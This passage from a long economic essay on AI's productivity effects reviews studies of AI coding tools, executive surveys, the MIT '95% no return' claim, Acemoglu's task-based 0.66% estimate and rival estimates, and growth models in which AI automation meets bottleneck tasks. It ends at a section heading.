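Records of programmers' work cover far more people than trials do, and they let researchers follow a gain through several stages of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared the two groups 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

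The study covered three kinds of coding tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, some agents write code alongside the programmer, and others complete an assigned task alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a programmer's request for colleagues to review changes before they enter the shared code, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

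| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

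Excluding agents working alone, commits rose by 145%, almost five times the 30% rise in releases. People usually compare the rise in releases with a 180% rise in coding, which is slightly unfair because the 180% includes those agents and the 30% doesn't.

Some of the difference is probably padding, since agents tend to write wordier code. Demirer and colleagues attribute much of the rest to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimated how easily AI-produced code can substitute for this human work, and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means not very easily. A simplified version with equal weights shows what this implies:

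output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³]^(−1/3)

In a model where code, human work and output all start at 1, doubling the amount of code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by about 26%. Further progress then depends on AI taking over some of the human work.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. The researchers counted new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number rose in most of them after mid-2025, sharply in Apple's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store. Customers may need time to find the good ones, or many of the extra apps may not be worth finding. The study also leaves out programs that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

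### One company that doubled its output of code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

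AI use probably accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They found that AI use at the April 2026 level was associated with 46% more pull requests. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

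There was little sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests, although a target based on counting them gives a reason to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than maintenance work did. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing code became the main difficulty. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without comment. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that measure would not detect code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

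The company paid for unlimited AI use, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference may help explain why METR's first group of developers, who worked on projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code, did so badly with AI.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. An AI company's revenue from a customer can therefore grow twentyfold while the customer's output less than doubles. The tool may still be worth its price. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, $856 is less than 6% of that, and even a 14% gain in output would cover it, provided the additional changes are as valuable as the earlier ones.

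The two coding studies give different reasons why gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues found that early adopters of Claude Code became more productive when Anthropic released a better model, and they think improved models explain most of the growth. In the other study, He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but they could not separate the effect of practice from that of new models. If practice is responsible, firms could gain more from the models they already have, whereas gains that come from better models should keep growing only as long as models improve.

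### Hours saved and sales per employee

The firms with the most to gain from AI are not typical of the economy. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of them. The American and British surveys verified respondents' positions and did not pay them, which avoids the impostors who often answer paid business surveys. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years.

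Executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they accomplished in that time, it would raise their output over a 40-hour week by less than 4%.

The next round, in the summer of 2026, reached nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. Average use had risen to 2.1 hours a week, and executives estimated that AI had raised labour productivity growth by 0.2% a year over three years, or about 0.6% in total. Most firms could have seen no effect, since the average would be the same if a tenth of firms had gained 6% and the rest nothing.

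American firms in that round expected to spend about $300 billion on AI in 2026, and 2% of firms accounted for over half of the total. Across the American economy, the productivity gain so far of 0.6% would be worth roughly $190 billion a year, which is less than that one year's spending. The comparison is rough because the 0.6% is an average across seven countries and some of the spending will pay off later.

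*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* reports more positive results from a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives. They reported productivity gains, with the largest in finance and highly skilled services. The gains came mainly from higher revenue for the same labour and capital, not from more equipment per worker. However, a firm can also raise revenue by charging more or attracting a competitor's customers, and neither adds to the economy's real output.

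### Effects on profit

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of organisations in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of those who used AI at work, 80% believed it had improved their productivity. But only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and considered its effect significant.

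Several things could explain the gap. People may overestimate the time they save, as METR's developers did. An employee who saves an hour may use it for work that brings in no money, or the firm may spend more on AI than it saves. About 20% of respondents said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI.

Competition could also hide a real gain in company records. If every accounting firm can prepare tax returns in half the time, prices will fall and profits may not rise. Sales per employee could also stay the same, even though each employee prepares twice as many returns. National statistics are supposed to adjust output for price changes, so they should show the gain even if profits stay flat.

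McKinsey's respondents most often reported higher revenue from AI in marketing. But a firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival may increase its profit without adding to total output.

Executives in both surveys expect larger effects later. In the winter round, Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, with American executives expecting 2.25%. By the summer, the average forecast was 0.6% a year. These gains would be worthwhile but smaller than the one percentage point a year used earlier for a change on the scale of electrification. People can also overestimate AI's effect on their own firms. The share of McKinsey's 2025 respondents who expected AI to reduce their workforce was about double the share who reported a reduction a year later.

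### The claim that 95% of organisations saw no return

A 2025 report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. TechTarget's *Is the AI bubble about to burst, or is it recalibrating?* restated the figure as 95% of AI initiatives delivering no return. The two claims differ because an organisation with ten failed projects and one very profitable one can still get a return overall.

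The evidence behind the original figure was thin. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. None of these was a random sample. If the figure came from the 52 organisations alone, the successful 5% would be two or three of them.

The report also counted an AI tool as successful only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 5% refers to tools built for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had succeeded. The other 95% therefore includes the 80% that had never run a pilot. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The report put successful use of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT at about 40% of organisations.

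The 95% figure therefore deserves almost no weight as a failure rate. The executive surveys, which have much better data, support the weaker claim that most firms using AI had not noticed an effect on productivity by the start of 2026.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share using it rose from 5% in February 2024 to 18% in December 2025, but about half of that apparent rise may be due to a change in the question's wording. Until late 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function, which includes tasks such as writing advertisements or sorting invoices, and the share jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 17% around the time of the change. On the new question, the share reached 22% by the summer of 2026, according to the Federal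 Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

Other surveys give much higher figures. In the summer round of the executive survey, 78% of firms used AI. In McKinsey's survey, almost nine in ten respondents reported regular use in at least one part of their organisation. The Census Bureau counts every business equally, including millions with only a few employees, and larger firms are more likely to use AI. In February 2024, the 5% of businesses that used AI employed about 9% of workers.

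Like the counts of users that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, none of these figures measures how much work people do with AI.

### Growth from building and growth from use

AI-related investment added 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2025, according to the IMF estimate that Observer cited. That contribution came from construction and equipment purchases, not from the use of AI.

Imports reduce the amount that AI investment adds to US output. Suppose a company builds a data centre in Ohio for $10 billion and spends $6 billion of that on chips and servers from abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so US output rises by only $4 billion. Much of the money spent on AI goes to equipment, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. An estimate of AI's contribution to growth will be too high if it counts the equipment as investment without subtracting the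 imports.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. The four large cloud companies plan to increase their investment from $410 billion to about $730 billion in 2026, a rise equal to about 1% of US output. If they spent the whole increase in America and 60% of it went on imports, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth. If they spent $730 billion again in 2027, their investment would add nothing to growth that year, and if they spent less, it would reduce growth.

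AI can keep raising output after that only if firms use it to produce more, as a hospital would by treating more patients with the same staff.

### What people get without paying

Output statistics value most services at the price people pay, so they leave out most of the benefit of a free chatbot. If someone uses one to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $300, measured output falls by $300, even though that person may be better off.

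This affects households more than businesses. If a bakery uses a free chatbot to plan its deliveries and sells more bread as a result, measured output includes the extra bread and omits only the value of the chatbot itself.

The unrecorded value of free AI services could be large compared with AI companies' sales. If a billion people each got $500 a year in unrecorded benefit, the total would be $500 billion, more than four times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their autumn 2026 pace. But it would be only 0.4% of world output. Much of AI's early benefit could therefore be missing from national statistics, but a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would still show up in them.

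### What the productivity statistics could detect

US labour productivity, measured as output per hour, fell in the first quarter of 2025 and then grew at an annual rate of more than 4% in each of the next two quarters. Neither change is good evidence about AI. Quarterly figures swing this much because firms adjust output and staffing at different times, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revises its estimates.

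Averaging productivity growth over more years makes a gain from AI easier to detect. Suppose that without AI, yearly growth would typically differ from its long-run average by about one percentage point. Averaging over n years reduces the typical error to 1/√n points. If we call a gain detectable only when it is at least twice the typical error, a gain of g points a year takes about 4/g² years of data to detect.

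| Extra productivity growth | Example | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points a year | executives' estimate for the past three years | about 100 |
| 0.6 points a year | their forecast for the next three years | about 11 |
| 1 point a year | a gain on the scale of electrification | about 4 |
| 5 points a year | industrialisation within 30 years | less than 1 |

With three full years of data since ChatGPT's release, from 2023 to 2025, national statistics could detect a gain that added 1.2 percentage points or more to annual productivity growth. Growth on the scale of industrialisation would have been easy to detect, and it has not happened. Its absence is little evidence for or against forecasts that depend on systems more capable than today's. National figures could not detect a gain as small as the one executives report, and the early dip in the productivity J-curve could hide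 a somewhat larger one.

Detection would take longer than the table implies, because nobody knows exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Faster average growth could also have another cause, such as a recovery from a recession. The evidence that AI was the cause would be stronger if productivity rose most in the industries that use it most, and if those industries had not already been growing faster before they adopted it. Even if AI began adding a percentage point to annual productivity growth in 2026, the national average would not show it clearly until about 2030.

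## Estimates that multiply tasks affected by cost saved

Economists have used task-level trials to forecast AI's effect on whole economies. They estimate how much of the economy's work AI will affect over the next ten years, then multiply that by the average cost saving on that work. The best-known estimate, by Daron Acemoglu, is that total factor productivity will rise by 0.66% over the whole decade.

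### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

Suppose an economy spends $5 of every $100 of its costs on certain tasks, and those tasks become 20% cheaper. The same output now costs $99, so productivity rises by about 1%. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the tasks fit together, because in a competitive economy the amount firms spend on a task reflects how much it contributes to output.

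The share of the economy affected also limits the total saving. Even if AI did the $5 of work for free, it would save only $5.

### Where Acemoglu's 0.66% comes from

Acemoglu, who teaches at MIT and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, first circulated his estimate in April 2024. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), uses inputs from other researchers' work.

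To estimate the share of work that AI could affect, he used 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They went through a US government database of the tasks in each occupation and marked a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. Exposed tasks made up 19.9% of the economy by value.

Firms won't use AI on a task if it costs more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied this for computer vision (software that interprets images). They found that at current costs, American firms would gain from using it for 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to all exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6% of the economy (0.199 × 0.23).

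He based the saving on two studies. One found a 40% gain in professional writing tasks, and an early version of the customer support study found 14%, for an average of 27%. The 27% saving applies only to labour, which accounts for a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total cost saving is 14.4%.

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Later papers often quote 0.7% because the first draft gave 0.71%, a figure recorded in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The draft's estimate was higher because it used a labour share of 57% instead of about 53%.

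Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the studies covered tasks that AI learns easily, where success is clear. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. Allowing for them lowers his estimate to less than 0.53%. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely estimate directly how quickly the gains shrink as AI moves into harder work.

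Output should rise by more than total factor productivity, because higher productivity makes more equipment worth buying. In a standard growth model, the eventual rise in output is the productivity gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 57%, a 0.66% productivity gain raises output by about 1.2%. A larger investment boom could raise output further. Acemoglu's usual figure for the GDP gain is about 1.5% over the decade.

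An estimate this low would also be bad for investors. If AI saved firms worldwide 0.66% of world output, that would be worth about $780 billion a year at the end of the decade. On the assumptions used earlier, repaying what the four large cloud companies are spending in 2025 and 2026 would take $586 billion of revenue a year. AI sellers would have to collect three-quarters of their customers' savings, unless people paid a great deal for AI outside work.

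### Other economists' inputs

Philippe Aghion, who won a Nobel prize in 2025, and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a result ten times as large. They took 60% as the exposed share of the economy. They objected that Svanberg's 23% for the profitable share leaves out future falls in the cost of AI. In Svanberg's projections, that share reaches about 50% within ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year, and 80% if they halve every year. Aghion and Bunel also added a trial that found a 56% gain for programmers, which brought the average labour saving to 40%. Their central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 1.24.

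Economists at the OECD estimate exposure industry by industry and replace the profitable share with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core business. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) assumed that AI would spread as electricity did in their slow case, as computers and the internet did in the middle case, and as mobile phones did in the fast case. In the United States, 30% to 60% of firms would then be using AI in their core business by 2034. They applied a task-level gain of 30% to equipment as well as labour, since a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. Including equipment makes their result almost twice as large as it would be with labour alone.

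The highest estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which projects that improving models will make workers 175% more productive on exposed tasks, on average over the decade. It multiplies this by Eloundou's 19.9% and a labour share of 57% to get a gain of 19.9%. This treats a rise in output per worker as if it were a cut in cost, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who gets 2.75 times as much done needs 64% less time for each task, and putting 64% into the same formula gives a gain of 7%. The calculation also leaves out any test of whether using AI would be profitable, and applying Acemoglu's 23% to account for this lowers the gain to 1.7%.

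| Estimate | Share of work exposed | Share of that profitable, or of firms using AI | Saving in total cost | Gain in total factor productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, low | 18.5% | 23% | 15.4% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | 60% | 50% | 22.8% | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, high | 68% | 80% | 22.8% | 1.24 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | about 10% to 80%, by industry | 30% to about 60% by 2034 | 30% | 0.4 to 1.3 (labour productivity) |
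| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | no limit | 99.8% | 2.0 |

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) have since studied 65 American industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* and estimated that AI could raise annual total factor productivity growth by up to 0.9 percentage points.

Exposure explains the largest part of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Replacing his 19.9% with their 60% triples the result. Using their profitable share multiplies it by another 2.2, and using their cost saving multiplies it by another 1.6. But the two exposure figures measure different things. The 60% comes from an IMF study that counted people in highly exposed occupations, so it includes all of a lawyer's work, even the parts AI can't help with. I think that makes it too high.

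The 23% estimate is also weak because it covers only image software, at prices from a single point in time. A language model can do many kinds of work without a separate system for each, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen far faster than 22% a year. But firms still have to pay to reorganise work around the models, so the share that is profitable to automate may not rise as quickly as prices fall.

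Trial results account for less of the disagreement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15% to 30%, and controlled studies usually find 20% to 60%. Acemoglu's 27% is already near the top of the workplace range.

### Acemoglu's sum with two inputs changed

This calculation illustrates how sensitive the result is by keeping Acemoglu's saving of 14.4% and changing the other two inputs to figures that OECD evidence could support.

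About a quarter of American output comes from the five most exposed industries, which include finance and professional services. Up to 80% of tasks in those industries are exposed if models can use other software, as they now routinely do. In farming, mining and construction, at most about 30% of tasks are exposed. Even if every other industry were only that exposed, the average for the economy would be a little over 40%. The middle of the OECD's range for the share in use in 2034 is 45%.

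0.40 × 0.45 × 0.144 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6% over ten years

That is four times Acemoglu's result, and changing only one of the two inputs would double his result. With the extra investment that higher productivity brings, output would be about 4.5% higher after ten years, a little under half of the 10% gain that would be on the scale of electrification. To reach 10%, AI would have to cut labour costs by about 60% on the work it affects. Workplace trials of AI assistants have rarely found savings close to that, but an agent that completes a whole task and needs only a quick check might achieve them.

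### When the changes are large

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Suppose a company spends $10 of every $100 on translation and AI makes translation 10% cheaper. The company's productivity rises by about 1% however it responds. If translation becomes 90% cheaper, the gain depends much more on the response. A company that needs no more translation than before saves $9, so its productivity rises by about 10%. One that keeps spending $10 and finds good uses for ten times as much translation could gain about 26%, under the usual assumption that the best share of spending on each task stays constant.

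This hardly affects Acemoglu's estimate, since he assumes that costs fall by only 14.4%. The theorem would give a much larger answer with larger inputs, but it becomes unreliable for the forecasts that critics most want to test with it, in which AI makes many kinds of work nearly free. The error could go either way, because tasks that AI can't do may limit output.

### What the formula leaves out

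The formula covers cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. An economist who applied it to electric motors in the 1890s would have counted the saving on factory power but missed the gain from new factory layouts.

Aghion and Bunel warn that their estimate also omits AI's help in producing ideas. They explain that automating a fixed list of tasks raises productivity while firms adopt AI, after which growth returns to its old rate, but more productive research could raise the growth rate permanently.

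*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these are AI's most important effects and that Acemoglu dismisses them too briefly for a paper about the whole economy. That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites 0.66% as a limit on what AI can ever do, but it is weaker against Acemoglu's own claim, which covers ten years. He set aside a revolution in science because he thought it unlikely to have large effects in that time. Discoveries take time to reach the economy, since a new drug or material needs testing and then a factory. He also argued that some new uses of AI, such as manipulating people online, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

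Acemoglu believes new tasks could be valuable. He told *Fortune* that AI would make the real difference by letting workers do things they couldn't do before, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü profesör uyardı*, a Turkish report on the interview. But he thinks the industry is concentrating too much on automation. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026), he called for a shift towards "pro-worker AI".

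The exposure ratings are also limited because they describe the language models of 2023. Eloundou and colleagues could ask how much faster a person would work with such a model, but they could not observe agents that work alone for hours. Acemoglu replies that workers would still be difficult to replace even with better agents. In Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026), he gives the example of an X-ray technician. AI might process the images, but the technician also takes patients' histories, organises records and talks to colleagues.

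### Acemoglu's view in late 2026

In an essay in the autumn of 2026, Acemoglu kept his forecast that AI would take over about 5% of what people do within ten years and add about 1.5% to GDP. He called the 5% "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. The Russian edition of Inc. reported that he acknowledged models had improved faster than he expected. He kept the forecast because few applications both are easy to adopt and change how firms produce things.

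His explanation of the 5% has changed. In the paper, only about a quarter of exposed tasks counted because using AI on the rest would not be profitable. In the essay, he expects firms to automate a quarter of exposed tasks within ten years because electricity and computers also spread slowly. The new argument is better because it doesn't rely on the price of image software. But it makes the forecast depend on AI spreading no faster than those technologies did, which is one of the main points in dispute.

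He illustrates the gap between capability and usefulness with speech recognition, which he has relied on since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. A recent version of his software was advertised as 99% accurate, but he still has to reread every letter because errors in the remaining 1% can change the meaning.

Surveys of executives don't yet contradict Acemoglu's forecast. Klement noted in *High hopes* that the gain of about 0.3% over three years reported in early 2026 was in line with Acemoglu's pessimism. In the summer round, past and expected gains add up to about 2.4% more output per worker by 2029. That is well above Acemoglu's forecast for a full decade, but most of it is still a prediction.

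### Electrification and larger forecasts

Task-based estimates show that AI could produce a gain on the scale of electrification within ten years, but only if it affects a large share of the economy's work and saves more on that work than most workplace trials have found. Both can be measured as firms adopt AI, so the forecast can be corrected within a few years. Published estimates vary widely, mostly because researchers disagree about how much work AI will affect, so any single estimate, high or low, is weak evidence about whether a gain that large will happen.

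The method can't show whether AI will match industrialisation within 30 years. To multiply output sevenfold only by making existing work cheaper, AI would have to remove 86% of all production costs. That is far outside the range in which the theorem is reliable, and a calculation based on a fixed list of tasks leaves out the new industries and discoveries that such a change would involve. Yeniçağ reported that Acemoglu believes large productivity gains would require systems close to artificial general intelligence, and that he thinks current language models are far from that. His low forecast follows partly from this judgement, so it isn't independent evidence that such systems won't arrive.

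## Growth models in which AI automates most work

Forecasts of growth on the scale of industrialisation, or faster, depend mainly on models in which AI can do most of the work people now do, including research. In these models, unlike in estimates such as Acemoglu's, AI helps produce the machines and ideas that lead to further growth.

### Why growth speeds up when machines replace workers

A bakery with one baker gains a lot from its first oven and very little from its tenth, because one person can't look after ten ovens. For the same reason, a country can't grow quickly for long just by buying machines. It also needs more workers or better technology, and it can't quickly get more workers by spending more.

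If a robot could do the baker's job, the owner could buy ten ovens and ten robots and bake ten times as much bread. An economy of such businesses could reinvest part of its output in machines, whose output would pay for still more machines. Suppose $1 of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, owners reinvest a fifth of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. Output then grows by 3% a year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05), about as fast as the world economy grows now. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11% a year, and a second doubling raises it to 27%.

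One such improvement would speed up growth only temporarily in an economy that still needs workers. If machines did all the work, it would raise growth permanently, and each further improvement would raise it again.

Those improvements have to come from research. Growth economists often use an equation like this one, a simplified version of a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of technology = c × R ÷ Aᵇ

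R is the amount of research, A is the level of technology, and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses values from earlier research that imply b = 3. At that value, research has to increase by 3% each time technology improves by 1% to keep technology improving at the same rate.

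Better technology also raises output, which can pay for more research. A 1% improvement raises output by 1% directly, and the extra output buys machines that raise it further. If machines and other capital earn a share *a* of national income, the total rise eventually comes to 1 ÷ (1 − a) per cent. With research spending at a constant share of output, growth accelerates when:

1 ÷ (1 − a) > b

Capital earned about 42% of income in American business in 2023. At that share, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by about 1.7%, too little to fund the 3% increase in research that the next improvement requires. Growth slows unless the number of researchers rises for some other reason, such as a growing population. If AI and robots replaced all workers, and only land and natural resources, earning 10% of income, remained in fixed supply, the same improvement would raise output by 10%. That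 would be more than enough to fund the extra research, so growth would accelerate. In this model, growth accelerates once capital earns more than two-thirds of income.

Taken literally, the accelerating case leads to infinite output in a finite time. That is impossible, so the equations can at most describe growth until it reaches a limit they omit.

### Ten thousand years of growth

Davidson thinks something like this feedback has operated before. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World output first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3% around 1400, and by more than 3% shortly after 1900. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose, so more output no longer led to a larger population, and growth soon stopped accelerating. AI could restore the feedback if output could fund more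 AI systems that produce ideas.

Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, and the curve reaches infinity in 2047. Estimates for early periods are much less reliable than modern ones, and Davidson gives more weight to the steady growth since 1900 when predicting the near future. He also considers stagnation plausible this century, since slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

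*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons why growth could become about ten times faster. Machines could replace workers and set off the feedback described above. The AI workforce could grow very quickly, which would raise output even without further improvements from research. Automating many tasks within a few years would also cause a large one-off rise in output, which would look like very fast growth while it lasted.

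Chip production gives the second reason some support. The world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, while the human population grows by less than 1%. But AI workers add to output only to the extent that they can do the work, and chips can't keep multiplying at that rate without taking up an ever larger share of the economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in such growth was unwarranted, partly because of uncertainty about regulation and physical bottlenecks.

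### The GATE model and $25 trillion of investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines these ideas with a simulation of how companies develop AI. Investment buys computing power and research into better chips and algorithms. Computing power trains models that can do more tasks, and it runs copies of those models as "digital workers". Their output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much the world invests each year to maximize people's benefit from consumption over time.

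Growth in GATE accelerates long before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho found that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year at roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. They also ran a more cautious version in which investors are uncertain, developers don't capture all the benefits of their research, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year at 40% of tasks and became explosive around full automation.

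They warn against taking the numbers literally. With its default settings, GATE produces growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

GATE's investment results bear on the complaint that AI spending has not paid for itself. The model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, which is about 60 times what the four large cloud companies spent on capital that year. When the model includes investors' uncertainty and research benefits that developers can't capture, the share is still about 15%.

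Potlogea and Ho explain that the figure is so large because AI could take over most of the work for which the world pays about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, it would be worth spending $25 trillion to bring it forward by more than six months. The spending comes years before the benefits, so by GATE's logic a long period of losses doesn't show that the investment is a mistake.

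However, the planner counts benefits to everyone, while a company can spend only what its investors expect to get back. If developers kept 2.2% of the benefit, as Nordhaus estimated past innovators did, bringing full automation forward by a year would be worth about $1.1 trillion to them. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend about that much in 2027. Shareholders could lose heavily if companies spent far more than that, even if the spending benefited the world.

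A more serious problem is that *GATE* assumes that full automation is achievable. In the model, AI can do any task once it has enough computing power, software alone can replace people even in physical work, and there is no limit on data. In the version with uncertain investors, the planner allows for the possibility that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, but in the simulation it never does. *GATE* is therefore useful for estimating what full automation would be worth, but it provides no evidence that full automation is achievable. It also leaves out improvements in technologies other than AI, which could make growth faster.

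Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. Investors may be missing an opportunity, or they may know of obstacles that the model omits.

### Bottleneck tasks

The main objection to these models is that a few tasks AI can't do could hold back everything else. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs people to operate on patients, at least until robots can. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks, or weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included them in a 2019 growth model. They found that AI could cause explosive growth if it automated all production and research, but that bottlenecks might prevent this if it automated only part of the work.

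How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily tasks can replace one another, the elasticity of substitution that Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for code and the human work around it. Suppose that all tasks are equally important, people do all of them at first, and the elasticity is 0.5. Setting the initial amount of each task to 1 gives:

output = 1 ÷ average of (1 ÷ amount of each task)

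If AI makes half of the tasks free and unlimited, 1 ÷ amount falls to zero for those tasks. The average across all tasks falls from 1 to 0.5, so output doubles. If the displaced workers also move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice as many workers, so the average falls to 0.25 and output quadruples. If AI makes 90% of tasks free and unlimited, output rises tenfold if the displaced workers stay idle and a hundredfold if they move.

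The table repeats the calculation with the lower elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use and the higher one implied by GATE's default settings.

| Tasks that become free | Freed workers | Elasticity 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 (GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | idle | 1.3 times the output | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | move to other tasks | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.8 times |
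| 90% | idle | 2.7 times | 10 times | 34 times |
| 90% | move to other tasks | 27 times | 100 times | 345 times |

Growth rates depend on how long the change takes. Doubling output over 20 years adds about 3.5% a year to growth, and quadrupling it adds about 7.2%. The calculation also helps explain GATE's early acceleration. With GATE's elasticity, making 30% of tasks free and moving their workers to the remaining tasks would raise output about 2.5-fold, equivalent to 20% growth for five years.

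Industrialisation-scale change within 30 years therefore doesn't require AI to automate everything. Growth at the existing rate of 2% a year would raise output per head 1.8-fold in that time, so AI would have to raise it a further 3.9-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI could do this by making about half of all tasks free, provided the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would have to make about 61% of tasks free. If the displaced workers stay idle, the required share rises to 74% with an elasticity of 0.5 and 96% with an elasticity of 0.3. The forecast therefore depends as much on whether people can change jobs as on how many tasks AI can do.

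This example makes assumptions that favor AI, because in practice no task becomes completely free and many workers can't easily retrain. But it also leaves out the feedback in which higher output leads to more research, which raises output further.

### How bottlenecks slow the explosion

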